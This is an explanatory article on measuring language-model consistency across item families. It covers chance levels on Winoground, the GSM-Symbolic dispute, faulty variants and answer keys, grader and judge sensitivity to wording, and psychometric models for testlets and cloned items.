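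These percentages measure how unusual a score is rather than how far it is from chance, so they depend on the size of the test. If the test had 1,000 pairs and both models kept the same accuracies and all-correct scores, the first model's relative consistency would rise to almost 100% and the second's would fall to about 2%. The within-family correlations would stay at about 0.12 and −0.07, both small.

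A more serious problem is that the formula treats all items as equally hard, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly in half the pairs and a 35% chance in the rest, with independent errors within each pair. Its mean accuracy is 65%, and it completes about 51% of pairs on average, because (0.95² + 0.35²)/2 = 0.5125. In a test of 100 pairs, 51 complete pairs at that accuracy would give a relative consistency of nearly 100%, solely because some pairs are easier for the model than others. A high value is therefore weak evidence that a model treats related items consistently. A low value is more informative, because differences in difficulty between families would normally raise it.

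Low values occur mostly when an edit changes the meaning. Johnson and Marasović calculated relative consistency for a language model, now old, on CondaQA, a reading test about negation. The test pairs each question with a paraphrase, with a version that negates something else, and with a version without the negation. The model's accuracy was almost the same on all three kinds of pair:

| Edit | Items right | Pairs right | Relative consistency |
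|---|---|---|---|
| Negation paraphrased | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100.0% |
| Something else negated | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% |
| Negation removed | 67.1% | 42.4% | 10.1% |

The formula for pairs gives a within-family correlation of about 0.63 for the paraphrases and a slightly negative one for the other two edits. A tendency to repeat the first answer, like BERT's on the film reviews, could explain this pattern. The beta-binomial model can't represent a negative correlation, so it suits families whose edits preserve the answer better than families whose edits change it. The same AI model can also have very different correlations under different edits.

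For families of b items, the counting formula becomes

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × G(n − c, b, a − cb)

where G counts the ways to distribute the remaining right answers without completing another family. Johnson and Marasović advise against using this version in most cases, because a strong link between two items can hide the lack of one elsewhere. Take families of an original, a paraphrase and a negated version, with 70% accuracy on each. If the model always gets the first two both right or both wrong, and the third is independent of them, it completes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of families. Independent errors throughout would give 34%. The family looks consistent, but the model handles the negated version no more consistently than chance. Johnson and Marasović recommend testing one feature at a time, with pairs in which one item has the feature and the other lacks it.

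### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses can account for part of the gap between mean accuracy and the all-correct score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses independently each time on the rest. Its mean accuracy is 60% plus a quarter of 40%, or 70%. Its all-correct score on families of four is 60% plus 40%/256, or 60.2%, which is a better estimate of how much the model knows.

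The correction works only if the guesses vary. If the model always guesses "A" and the variants only reword the question, it gets the whole family right whenever "A" is correct. If "A" is correct for a quarter of the questions it doesn't know, its all-correct score is 70%, the same as its mean accuracy.

Rotating the answer options keeps a model that is purely guessing from gaining by favoring one letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with the options in four rotations, so that the right answer appeared once at each letter. If a model guesses the letters with probabilities a, b, c and d, its chance of guessing all four rotations right is a × b × c × d. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this product is largest when each is a quarter, which gives 1/256. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B,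 chose "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order. Even with rotation, such a habit may still affect answers that the model partly knows.

### Winoground's chance level

Chance is harder to calculate when several comparisons use the same scores. For example, *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models understand how words combine to describe a picture. It contains 400 groups of two images and two captions. The captions in each group use the same words in a different order, as in "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". The model scores how well the image and caption match in each of the four possible combinations.

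A group passes the *text score* if each image gives a higher number with its own caption than with the other caption. It passes the *image score* if each caption gives a higher number with its own image. It passes the *group score* if it passes both. (*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) attaches the names "text" and "image" the other way round.)

If the model's numbers are random, each of the first two scores has a chance level of 1/4, because each requires two independent comparisons to come out right. The group score has a chance level of 1/6, or 16.7%. To pass it, both correct combinations must get higher numbers than both incorrect ones, so they must be the top two of the four. There are six possible top pairs, all equally likely, and one of them is right. Multiplying the chance levels of the first two scores would give 1/16, which is too low because both scores use the same four numbers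 and so are not independent.

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached that level on the group score. The best scored 14.5%, while crowdworkers scored 85.5%. Scores well below chance suggest that a model is making a systematic error rather than guessing at random. Most models scored zero on groups whose two images came from the same photo series, and Thrush and colleagues infer that these models gave the same image the higher score whatever the caption.

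### Does a matching score answer the same question?

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score is stricter than necessary and so understates what models can do. Its alternative, the *matching score*, uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which leaves only two ways to pair them. The model passes if the two numbers for the correct pairing add up to more than the two for the swapped pairing. The chance level is 1/2.

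On Winoground, SigLIP-B16, a small model that compares images with text, goes from 10.25% under the group score to 67% under the matching score. GPT-4.1 goes from 69.75% to 91.38%, which Zhu and colleagues present as the first result above the human score of 85.5%. They also point out that a tester can train a model on the pairing it has chosen, and if that pairing is correct, the retrained model will pass the group score as well.

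That last step doesn't demonstrate hidden ability, because it works for any pairing the model chooses. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it would raise the score of a model that guesses at random from 1/6 to 1/2, so a matching score has to be judged against 50%. SigLIP-B16's 67% is only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

Two invented groups illustrate what the matching score accepts. The correct combinations are image 1 with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2:

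| | Image 1, caption 1 | Image 1, caption 2 | Image 2, caption 1 | Image 2, caption 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Second group | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

In the first group, each image gets a higher number with its own caption than with the other, but image 2 gets higher numbers than image 1 with both captions. Caption 1 is therefore matched to the wrong image, and the group fails under the group score. The correct pairing still wins under the matching score, by 0.66 to 0.63. There is a good case for giving credit here, because if image 2 simply suits the shared words better, its higher numbers don't indicate confusion about which caption describes it.

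In the second group, the correct pairing also scores higher, at 0.63 to 0.56. But the model gives the wrong caption a higher score for image 2, so it would answer incorrectly if shown only that image and asked which caption fitted. The matching score doesn't reveal this error because the model's large margin for the correct caption on image 1 outweighs it.

*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) measured how common each situation is in five models that, like SigLIP, score images against captions. In 60% to 64% of the groups that failed the image score, as in the first example, the correct pairing won, but a general difference between the two images made at least one comparison fail. Anudeep and Poddar then removed from each image's representation the part that reflects what the two captions have in common. This leaves every image's choice of caption unchanged, and they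 prove that it makes the group score equal to the original text score. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the group score rose from 9% to 31%.

The same model's matching score was 64.5%. Every group that passes the text score also passes the matching score, so in 33.5% of groups the model found the right pairing even though at least one image scored higher with the wrong caption. These groups made up more than half of its matching successes. Zhu and colleagues are right that this model lost points on the group score for something other than misreading the captions. But correcting for that gives a score of 31%, not far above the 25% that random numbers would get on the text score.

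The claim about people doesn't hold up either, because it compares GPT-4.1's matching score with a human group score. Crowdworkers saw one image and one caption at a time, and the human score for each pair was the share of workers who said the image and caption matched. Any group that passes the text score or the image score also passes the matching score. People passed the text score on 89.5% of groups, the image score on 88.5% and both on 85.5%, so they passed at least one on 89.5 + 88.5 − 85.5 = 92.5%. Their matching score must therefore be at least 92.5%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 91.38%.

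The matching score also gives the model the information that each of the two captions belongs to a different one of the two images. Zhu and colleagues removed the grouping and had SigLIP-B16 match all the images in the test to all the captions at once. On Winoground, it got 44.4% of the matches right, compared with 67% when the groups were known. On ColorSwap, a similar test about colours, it scored 88% both ways. The drop on Winoground isn't surprising, since each image now had hundreds of possible captions, but it indicates how much the grouping can help.

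The matching score therefore measures only whether a model can pair two captions with two images, given that each caption fits one of the images. That suits a program sorting a known set of photographs and captions. For a user with one photograph, the text score is more relevant.

### Was it the variant or the luck of the draw?

With only one attempt at each variant, a tester can't tell a model that always fails one particular variant from a model that sometimes fails each of them. Suppose one model has a 75% chance of solving each of a family's four variants, while another always solves three and never solves the fourth. If each model tries every variant once, the first will get exactly three right 42% of the time, and the second always will. Ten attempts at each variant make them easy to tell apart. The first model might have 8, 7, 9 and 6 successes, while the second will have 10, 10, 10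 and 0.

The same idea extends to a whole test. *Brittlebench* derives a split of the variation in right and wrong marks into three parts:

total variance = variance between families + variance between variants of a family + variance between attempts at a variant

For the family just described, both models have a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The first model's variance is entirely between attempts, and the second's is entirely between variants.

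Even with repeated attempts, the raw success rates exaggerate the effect of the variants. Ten attempts at a 75% chance give success rates that vary with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so the first model's variants will appear to differ even though they don't. The tester has to subtract the variation that chance alone would produce. More attempts reduce this noise, but only adding wordings makes the sample of wordings more representative. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting how much the result changes with the choice of model, temperature (the setting for randomness) and scoring method, because their effects, unlike those of wording, don't average out within one design.

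Repeated attempts should also be independent of one another. In Ali's experiments, answers to unrelated questions showed no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together when each answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the random choice of words). That tendency appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a seed or a set of worked examples. If the variants of a family share a seed, the correlation within the family could come partly from the testing software.

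How much the noise matters depends on what is being scored. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) sampled each of 12 models 100 times on each of ten creative prompts. For originality, differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, the figures were 4% and 34%. The prompts were ten different tasks, not ten wordings of one task, but a tester who took one response to each could easily have mistaken noise in fluency for an effect of the prompt.

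Recent models can show very little error or chance variation on a simple task. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, and estimated the sure amount at which each model had no preference. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, this amount barely moved between repeated runs or when the wording or order of the options changed. For Claude Opus 5, the amount had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens between runs, and reversing the order of the options moved it by 0.95 tokens. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures indicate the opposite. The experiment measures agreement rather than accuracy, since no amount is correct. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often just calculate the expected value.

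If a variant seems to have an effect, the next step is to check whether it helps or hurts overall. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared 30 attempts at each original question with 30 attempts at a version with added context, using 26 models and high-school statistics questions. The differences in right answers centred near zero for every model. This makes a general loss of accuracy unlikely, but some questions could still have become harder and others easier. To find them, a tester would need to look for differences too large to be chance. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of 30 attempts will often differ by four right answers and occasionally by eight, even if the added context has no effect.

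The last possibility to rule out is that any change to the text would have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the variant of interest with paraphrases that alter a similar amount of text. When they applied this check to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Using the same check, they still found a clear gender bias on a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

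## Could the variants or the grader be at fault?

A low family score may also mean the test is faulty. Treating the score as a sign of inconsistency assumes that the answer key is right for every variant, that the variants are about equally hard, and that each has only one sensible reading.

The question about Janet's ducks can illustrate all three problems. If a rewording turns "$2 each" into "$2 a pair", she makes $9 a day, but the answer key still lists $18. If she instead has 1,647 eggs at $2.35 each, the method is the same but the arithmetic is harder. If an added sentence mentions that two of the eggs are small, some readers will assume she can't sell them.

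### How strict scoring magnifies a fault

Suppose 2% of variants have a wrong answer in the key, and the errors fall independently. A perfect model, which always gives the true answer, loses only two points of mean accuracy. But it passes just 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, of families of four. These are the highest all-correct scores it can expect at different error rates:

| Variants with a wrong key | Mean accuracy | Families of two | Families of four | Families of ten |
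|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 2% | 98% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 59.9% |

This calculation is for an imaginary test. The 92.2% happens to be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Humanity's First Exam, but that isn't evidence of errors in the exam's answer key.

Wrong answers in the key, like a model's own misses, fail fewer families when they are clustered. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong and each family has four items, a perfect model can pass 92% of families when no family contains two errors, but 98% when the tester has copied each wrong answer from a base item to all its variants.

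A wrong answer key can even help a model that makes the kind of mistake the variants were supposed to expose. In the "$2 a pair" version, a model that overlooks "a pair" answers 18 and is marked correct, while a model that reads carefully answers 9 and fails the family.

The share of families a model passes can't exceed its accuracy on the hardest variant. If a model solves each of three variants 98% of the time and a much harder fourth 80% of the time, its mean accuracy is 93.5%, but it can pass at most 80% of families.

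### Theorems that changed meaning

These faults should be easier to avoid in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a formal statement is true. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) took 103 theorems from the mathematical library of Lean, a proof-checking language, and asked nine models in plain English whether each was true. GPT-4o had reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, such as swapping the sides of an inequality, replacing a term with its definition, or changing a connective like "if and only if". The originals and rewordings came to 760 items.

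Lean had checked the original theorems, but not the rewordings. For those, Thomas and Thomas used algebra software where they could, along with fixed templates and human readers. The readers went through every rewording that unpacked a definition, but only a fifth of the simpler kinds. Thomas and Thomas also flagged any rewording that at least six of the nine models failed after passing the original, since a mistake shared by so many models may be a mistake in the question.

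Two people also read 30 items, including 15 connective variants, and found that seven of the 15 were flawed. GPT-4o had turned one-way statements into two-way ones. For example, a number that divides two others also divides their sum, but GPT-4o reworded this to state that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part. This is false because 3 divides 4 + 2 but divides neither 4 nor 2. The answer key still had TRUE, so models that correctly answered FALSE were marked wrong.

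Removing the seven flawed items cut the failure rate on connective variants from 22.2% to about 11%. Before that, these variants looked more than twice as hard as any other kind, with failure rates on the others ranging from 4.0% to 8.7%. Afterward, they were only slightly harder than the next hardest kind. Fifteen items are a small sample, though, and the two readers agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47.

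Faulty variants don't explain all the failures. Thomas and Thomas also looked at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, using only rewordings that had passed the audit. DeepSeek V3 still failed at least one rewording of 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at least one of 41.9%. Nearly all of Haiku's failures recurred when they sampled each answer eight times, so chance variation between samples doesn't explain them.

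Some questionable items probably remain, however. One of the paper's main examples of a model failure is Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering FALSE when asked whether 0 is less than or equal to the square root of every real number. The correct answer in the key is TRUE because Lean's library defines the square root of a negative number as zero. In ordinary mathematics, −1 has no real square root, so FALSE is a reasonable answer. Sonnet was inconsistent, because it had answered TRUE when the same claim was written with its sides swapped, but FALSE may have been the better answer.

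### What a panel of models can miss

Thomas and Thomas then tried their cross-model check on the rewordings in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?*, using 129 questions and four models. It flagged four rewordings, or 3.1%. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because GPT-4o had given the answer in the key to three of the four while most of the other models had not. The percentages correspond to these numbers of families passed:

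| Model | All 129 families | After removing four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

Each model was initially only one family ahead of the next, so the change in ranking reflects how close they were more than how good GPT-4o is.

The check also missed four problems that Thomas and Thomas found by reading 40 of the groups by hand. In the original version of one, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's 125 pounds, or 498 pounds. The rewording is so tangled that its standard reading gives 998. The models still gave answers that matched the key, so the check had no disagreement to detect.

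One of the four flagged items may also have been sound. It changed "half an hour" a day to "30 minutes", and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting back to hours. If the question still gave its rate per hour, the models were wrong and the rewording was fine. Automatically deleting such items would remove some of the failures the test was meant to find.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

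The best-known argument about unfair variants concerns grade-school arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers. A program generated 50 versions of each and calculated the answers, subject to conditions such as the answer being a whole number. People reviewed ten versions per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

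The researchers also made harder versions by adding clauses that matter, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with a clause that was supposed to be irrelevant. These are the results for five of the 25 models, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
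| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduced steps seen in training. Adding relevant clauses makes a problem harder for anyone, so the dispute is mainly about the new numbers and the irrelevant clauses.

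#### New numbers

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object to both the statistics and the numbers in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's accuracy varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. But if a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone will produce a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or four questions. Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79.1%, had a smaller standard deviation of about three points.

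The score on the original questions is also uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of 100 correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 93%. That range includes its 82.1% on the variants.

The new numbers may also have made the questions harder. One published template is based on a question with 62 toys in total and 14 bouncy balls, but it allows totals of 100 to 500 and 85 to 200 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models add numbers of different sizes and estimated their chances of getting all three sums in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6% with numbers like the originals and 82.1% with the template's. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. This example shows that the problem exists in one of the 100 templates, but we can't tell from it how common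 the problem is.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and examined the whole set. They allowed for some templates being harder than others and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. They also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

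A change that is not statistically significant could still be real, and most models in the 2024 study did score lower on the variants. However, those drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If the originals happen to have easier numbers, nearly all the models will do worse on the variants. The same pattern would appear if the models had memorised the originals.

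In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that arithmetic is too small a factor to explain the drop in scores. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But small differences add up over several steps. If a solution has four calculations and any error ruins it, those rates would leave 95.7% and 93.4% of solutions free of arithmetic errors, a gap of 2.3 points. Gemma2-9B's score dropped by 7.9 points, so arithmetic slips of this kind would explain less than a third of its drop.

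They accept that their results aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think someone who truly understands a question should always get it right when only the names change, so any variation in a model's results across such versions counts against it. They concede that people sometimes slip too, but believe this is very rare on such simple questions.

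This is a good argument for scoring each family as a unit, and changing only the names rules out harder arithmetic as a cause. But the argument relies on a much stricter standard for "reasoning" than most people would use, and Mirzadeh and colleagues report no test of people on their variants. It also doesn't show that average accuracy fell because the models can't reason.

#### Irrelevant clauses

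The largest drops came from the irrelevant clauses. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The mistake is understandable, because people expect a number in a school problem to be there for a reason.

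*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests whether this kind of ambiguity explains the drop. The original irrelevant-clause questions weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. For example, it accepted a clause about a discount for buying at least 50 of an item when the customer was buying fewer, but rejected a note that three of a player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the total.

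On the unfiltered questions, the models lost about as much accuracy as in 2024. On the filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current in 2024, so its smaller loss must come from the choice of questions.

The filter may have removed too much. It kept a clause about unpaid leave taken in an earlier month but rejected one about last month's sale price, although both describe past events that shouldn't affect the answer. When Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses, the two models agreed with a kappa of only 0.32, and one kept 12% of the clauses while the other kept 36%. The drop disappeared under either filter, but AI judges may call the same clauses ambiguous that confuse AI models, which would leave only the easy ones.

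Some of the 2024 failures were also clearly the models' own errors. One question gives the current prices of school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices.

The new results therefore undermine the claim that an irrelevant sentence makes models' scores collapse, but they don't show that models always ignore irrelevant information. The rerun didn't test current models, though I expect them to do at least as well on fair versions of these questions.

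### When the grader misses a right answer

Even with perfect variants, the grader must recognise a right answer in any form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that poor grading causes much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording. They ran seven models on six tests, each with 12 versions of the instructions and answer format, and compared rigid grading with an AI judge that was given the correct answer.

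Rigid grading took different forms. On multiple-choice tests, the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the options instead of checking a written answer. On a test about stories, it counted words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks against "50 years".

The difference was sometimes very large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under rigid grading and 0.5 with the AI judge. Gemma-2 averaged 90% with the judge, so its lowest score, which is what random guessing would get on four options, was evidently a grading failure. The judge also made model rankings more consistent across prompts. Among four open models, the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

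Rigid grading can be good enough. On a set of competition maths problems, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as steady as the AI judge's. But the grader needs to accept every correct form of an answer. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random, a model that answers every item correctly passes only 92.2% of families of four.

A steady average can still hide changes on individual questions. Three students graded answers to 50 questions from each test, with one model per test and all 12 prompts. These are the shares of questions on which the model was right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt:

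| Test | Same result under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as further evidence that prompts have little effect. That is reasonable for average accuracy but less so for family scoring, because even with human graders, the answers to 27% of questions switched between right and wrong. The all-correct score would be no higher than 73%, and probably lower, since some questions were answered wrong every time.

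Rigid matching can't explain those changes. Some may reflect guessing, particularly on GPQA Diamond, where a small model was answering very hard questions. On MATH, the prompts also used different worked examples, which is a bigger change than rewording an instruction. The study varied only the prompts around the questions, so its results don't apply to variants that change the numbers, reverse the problem or add a misleading fact.

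### Judges also depend on wording

An AI judge is a language model, so its verdicts may change with the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge evaluated every item twice under each of two differently worded instructions, so that the researchers could subtract the variation that occurs even when the wording stays the same.

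Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the effect was large enough to matter in practice. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, was on rating a summary's coherence from one to five. This doesn't overturn the results of Hua and colleagues, because their judge only had to compare an answer with the correct one. That is much easier than rating coherence or deciding without a reference whether a statement is true.

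Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense partly because one of its supposedly equivalent instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that understood both versions of the instruction would therefore seem to contradict itself, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

According to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording a judge's instructions can change its individual verdicts while its overall correlation barely changes. Instructions closer in meaning didn't produce steadier scores, and no single wording was best across all the datasets. One changed verdict is enough to fail a family, so testers should check a judge's individual decisions as well as its average.

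### Which checks catch which faults

No single safeguard covers every kind of fault:

| Safeguard | Wrong key | Harder variant | Ambiguous wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer the variants | Often | Yes | Often, if their answers split |
| Experts read the variants | Usually | Partly | Usually |
| AI models answer or review them | Sometimes | Poorly | Sometimes |
| A program computes the answers | Yes, if the text matches the formula | No | No |

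Human baselines are the most direct test of difficulty, because they measure whether people also find the new versions harder. When Gardner and colleagues checked their edited items, they found that those in one of their tests might be harder than the originals. But people make careless mistakes too, so a tester should look at which variants they miss, not only at their average score. For specialist questions, the people tested need to be specialists.

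Expert readers can find a false converse or a second reading that no model has noticed. But they are slow, and they don't always agree, as the kappa of 0.47 in FormInv shows. They may also underestimate how much harder a sum becomes for a language model when a number in it is larger.

Thomas and Thomas put the cost of an AI audit at under $10, and in a small trial with planted errors, the audit caught all eight that made the answer key wrong. But the reviewing model can make the same mistakes as the models being tested. ReverseMath has a related problem because it keeps a question only if a language model can solve it, which removes broken questions but may also remove fair ones that are hard.

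Programs are the most reliable way to get the arithmetic in an answer key right, and they can produce thousands of variants. But a program can't check whether a question's wording still matches its formula. A program computed the answers in GSM-Symbolic, and the later dispute was about the sizes of the numbers and the meaning of the sentences.

A practical approach is to let a program compute whatever it can, use several models to find suspicious variants, and have people decide which of those to remove. People should also check a random sample of the variants that no model flagged, since these will include any faults that all the models missed. It is best to decide on removals without knowing which model each one would help, and to publish the scores from before and after the removals.

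## How are family scores estimated, and how uncertain are they?

A family score is an estimate, even with sound variants and a perfect grader. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam comes from 136 families, and another 136 written in the same way would have given a somewhat different score. Exam boards have dealt with this problem for decades, because they also group related questions and must decide how to mark the groups and how much to trust the result.

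### All-or-nothing marking in exams

Medical exams often include grouped true/false questions, where candidates mark each of several statements true or false. Examiners can either give a point only when every answer in the group is right (the all-correct rule) or give partial credit. In *Multiple true-false items*, Lahner, Lorwald and colleagues (2018) compared three marking rules on 998 four-statement questions from 37 medical exams. They measured reliability, which is close to 1 when an exam consistently separates stronger candidates from weaker ones.

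| Marking rule | Average score | Reliability | Questions needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point if all four are right, otherwise none | 50% | 0.70 | 103 |
| One point for four right, half a point for three | 66% | 0.75 | 75 |
| A quarter of a point for each right answer | 82% | 0.75 | 74 |

All-or-nothing marking needs about 37% more questions to reach the same reliability, probably because it discards information by giving a candidate with three right answers the same zero as one with none. Lahner and colleagues recommend the half-point rule because the quarter-point rule makes most questions look easy. For the three invented models in the section on scoring rules, the half-point rule gives 70% to A, 80% to B and 40% to C. Model A's 70% is between its all-correct score of 40% and its mean accuracy of 85%.

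Not every study finds that partial credit helps. Tsai and Suen (1993), in *A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods*, found no statistically significant differences in reliability among six scoring rules. But the rule greatly affects the score. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, the average mark for the same answers to 18 grouped true/false questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.96, depending on the rule.

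These results only partly apply to AI tests. An exam ranks candidates by general knowledge, and a candidate who gets three statements right usually knows more than one who gets none. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can solve Janet's problem however it is worded needs the all-correct score, even if it is less precise. The medical candidates also got only 82% of the statements right. When the top models all get 96% to 98% of single questions right, their partial-credit scores differ little, so partial credit may no longer rank them more reliably than the all-correct score.

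### Testlets and cloned questions

Educational testers call a group of questions about one shared passage or figure a *testlet*. According to *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, an analysis that ignores the shared material overstates the test's reliability and the precision of each candidate's result. One remedy is to treat the whole testlet as a single question marked on a scale such as 0 to 4.

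Another approach is to add a term to the statistical model for how well each candidate copes with each testlet. *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets* (Bradlow, Wainer and Wang, 1998) applied such a model to questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. In their simulations, the error in the standard model's precision depended on how much these testlet effects varied and on how the test grouped its questions.

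Cloned questions are closer to the item families in AI tests. An adaptive exam chooses each question according to the candidate's earlier answers, so it needs a large stock of questions, and producing many versions of each is a cheap way to get one. The versions may not be equally hard, however. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, deal with this by giving each family its own distribution of difficulty. A simplified version of their model is

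log-odds that model s solves variant j of family i = θₛ − bᵢⱼ

bᵢⱼ ~ Normal(μᵢ, τᵢ²)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0 means a 50% chance and 2 means 88%. θₛ is the ability of the model taking the test, bᵢⱼ is the difficulty of the variant, μᵢ is the typical difficulty of the family, and τᵢ is how much difficulty varies within the family.

A simple proportion describes only the variants that the AI model has tried. The cloning model also estimates the chance of success on a variant that nobody has written yet. *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions* (Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson, 2003) introduced a curve for this purpose, which gives the probability of a right answer to a random item from the family at each level of ability. *Calibration of Polytomous Item Families Using Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Johnson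 and Sinharay, 2003) extended the method to items with graded marks.

Suppose a model has an 88% chance of answering a family's typical variant correctly. If all the variants are equally hard, it has the same chance on a new variant and a 60% chance of getting four new ones all right. If the variants differ in difficulty, with τ = 2, the model's chance is between 50% and 98% on about two-thirds of them. Its chance on a random new variant is then about 78%, and its chance of getting four all right is 36%.

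Statistical models like this also correct for small families. An AI model that gets four variants out of four right scores 100%, but it may not solve every further variant. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the beta-binomial model to stabilize the scores of tasks with few questions by combining each task's results with information from the other tasks. The same method works for families. If mean accuracy is 80% and the within-family correlation is 0.5, an AI model that gets all four variants in a family right has a 96% chance of getting the next one right and an 88% chance of getting the next four all right. If it gets none of the four right, its chance on the next variant is 16%.

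The cloning model's weakness is that it needs many test takers, because one AI model's failure on a family could mean either that the family is hard or that the model is unusually bad at it. An exam board can compare thousands of candidates, but an AI test may cover only a couple of dozen models, many of them from the same few companies.

### Why families are the units of evidence

If the story about Janet's ducks confuses a model, it will probably get several versions wrong, so the fifth version adds less evidence than a question about something else would. The *design effect* measures how much less. For families of m items with a within-family correlation of ρ,

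design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample = number of items ÷ design effect

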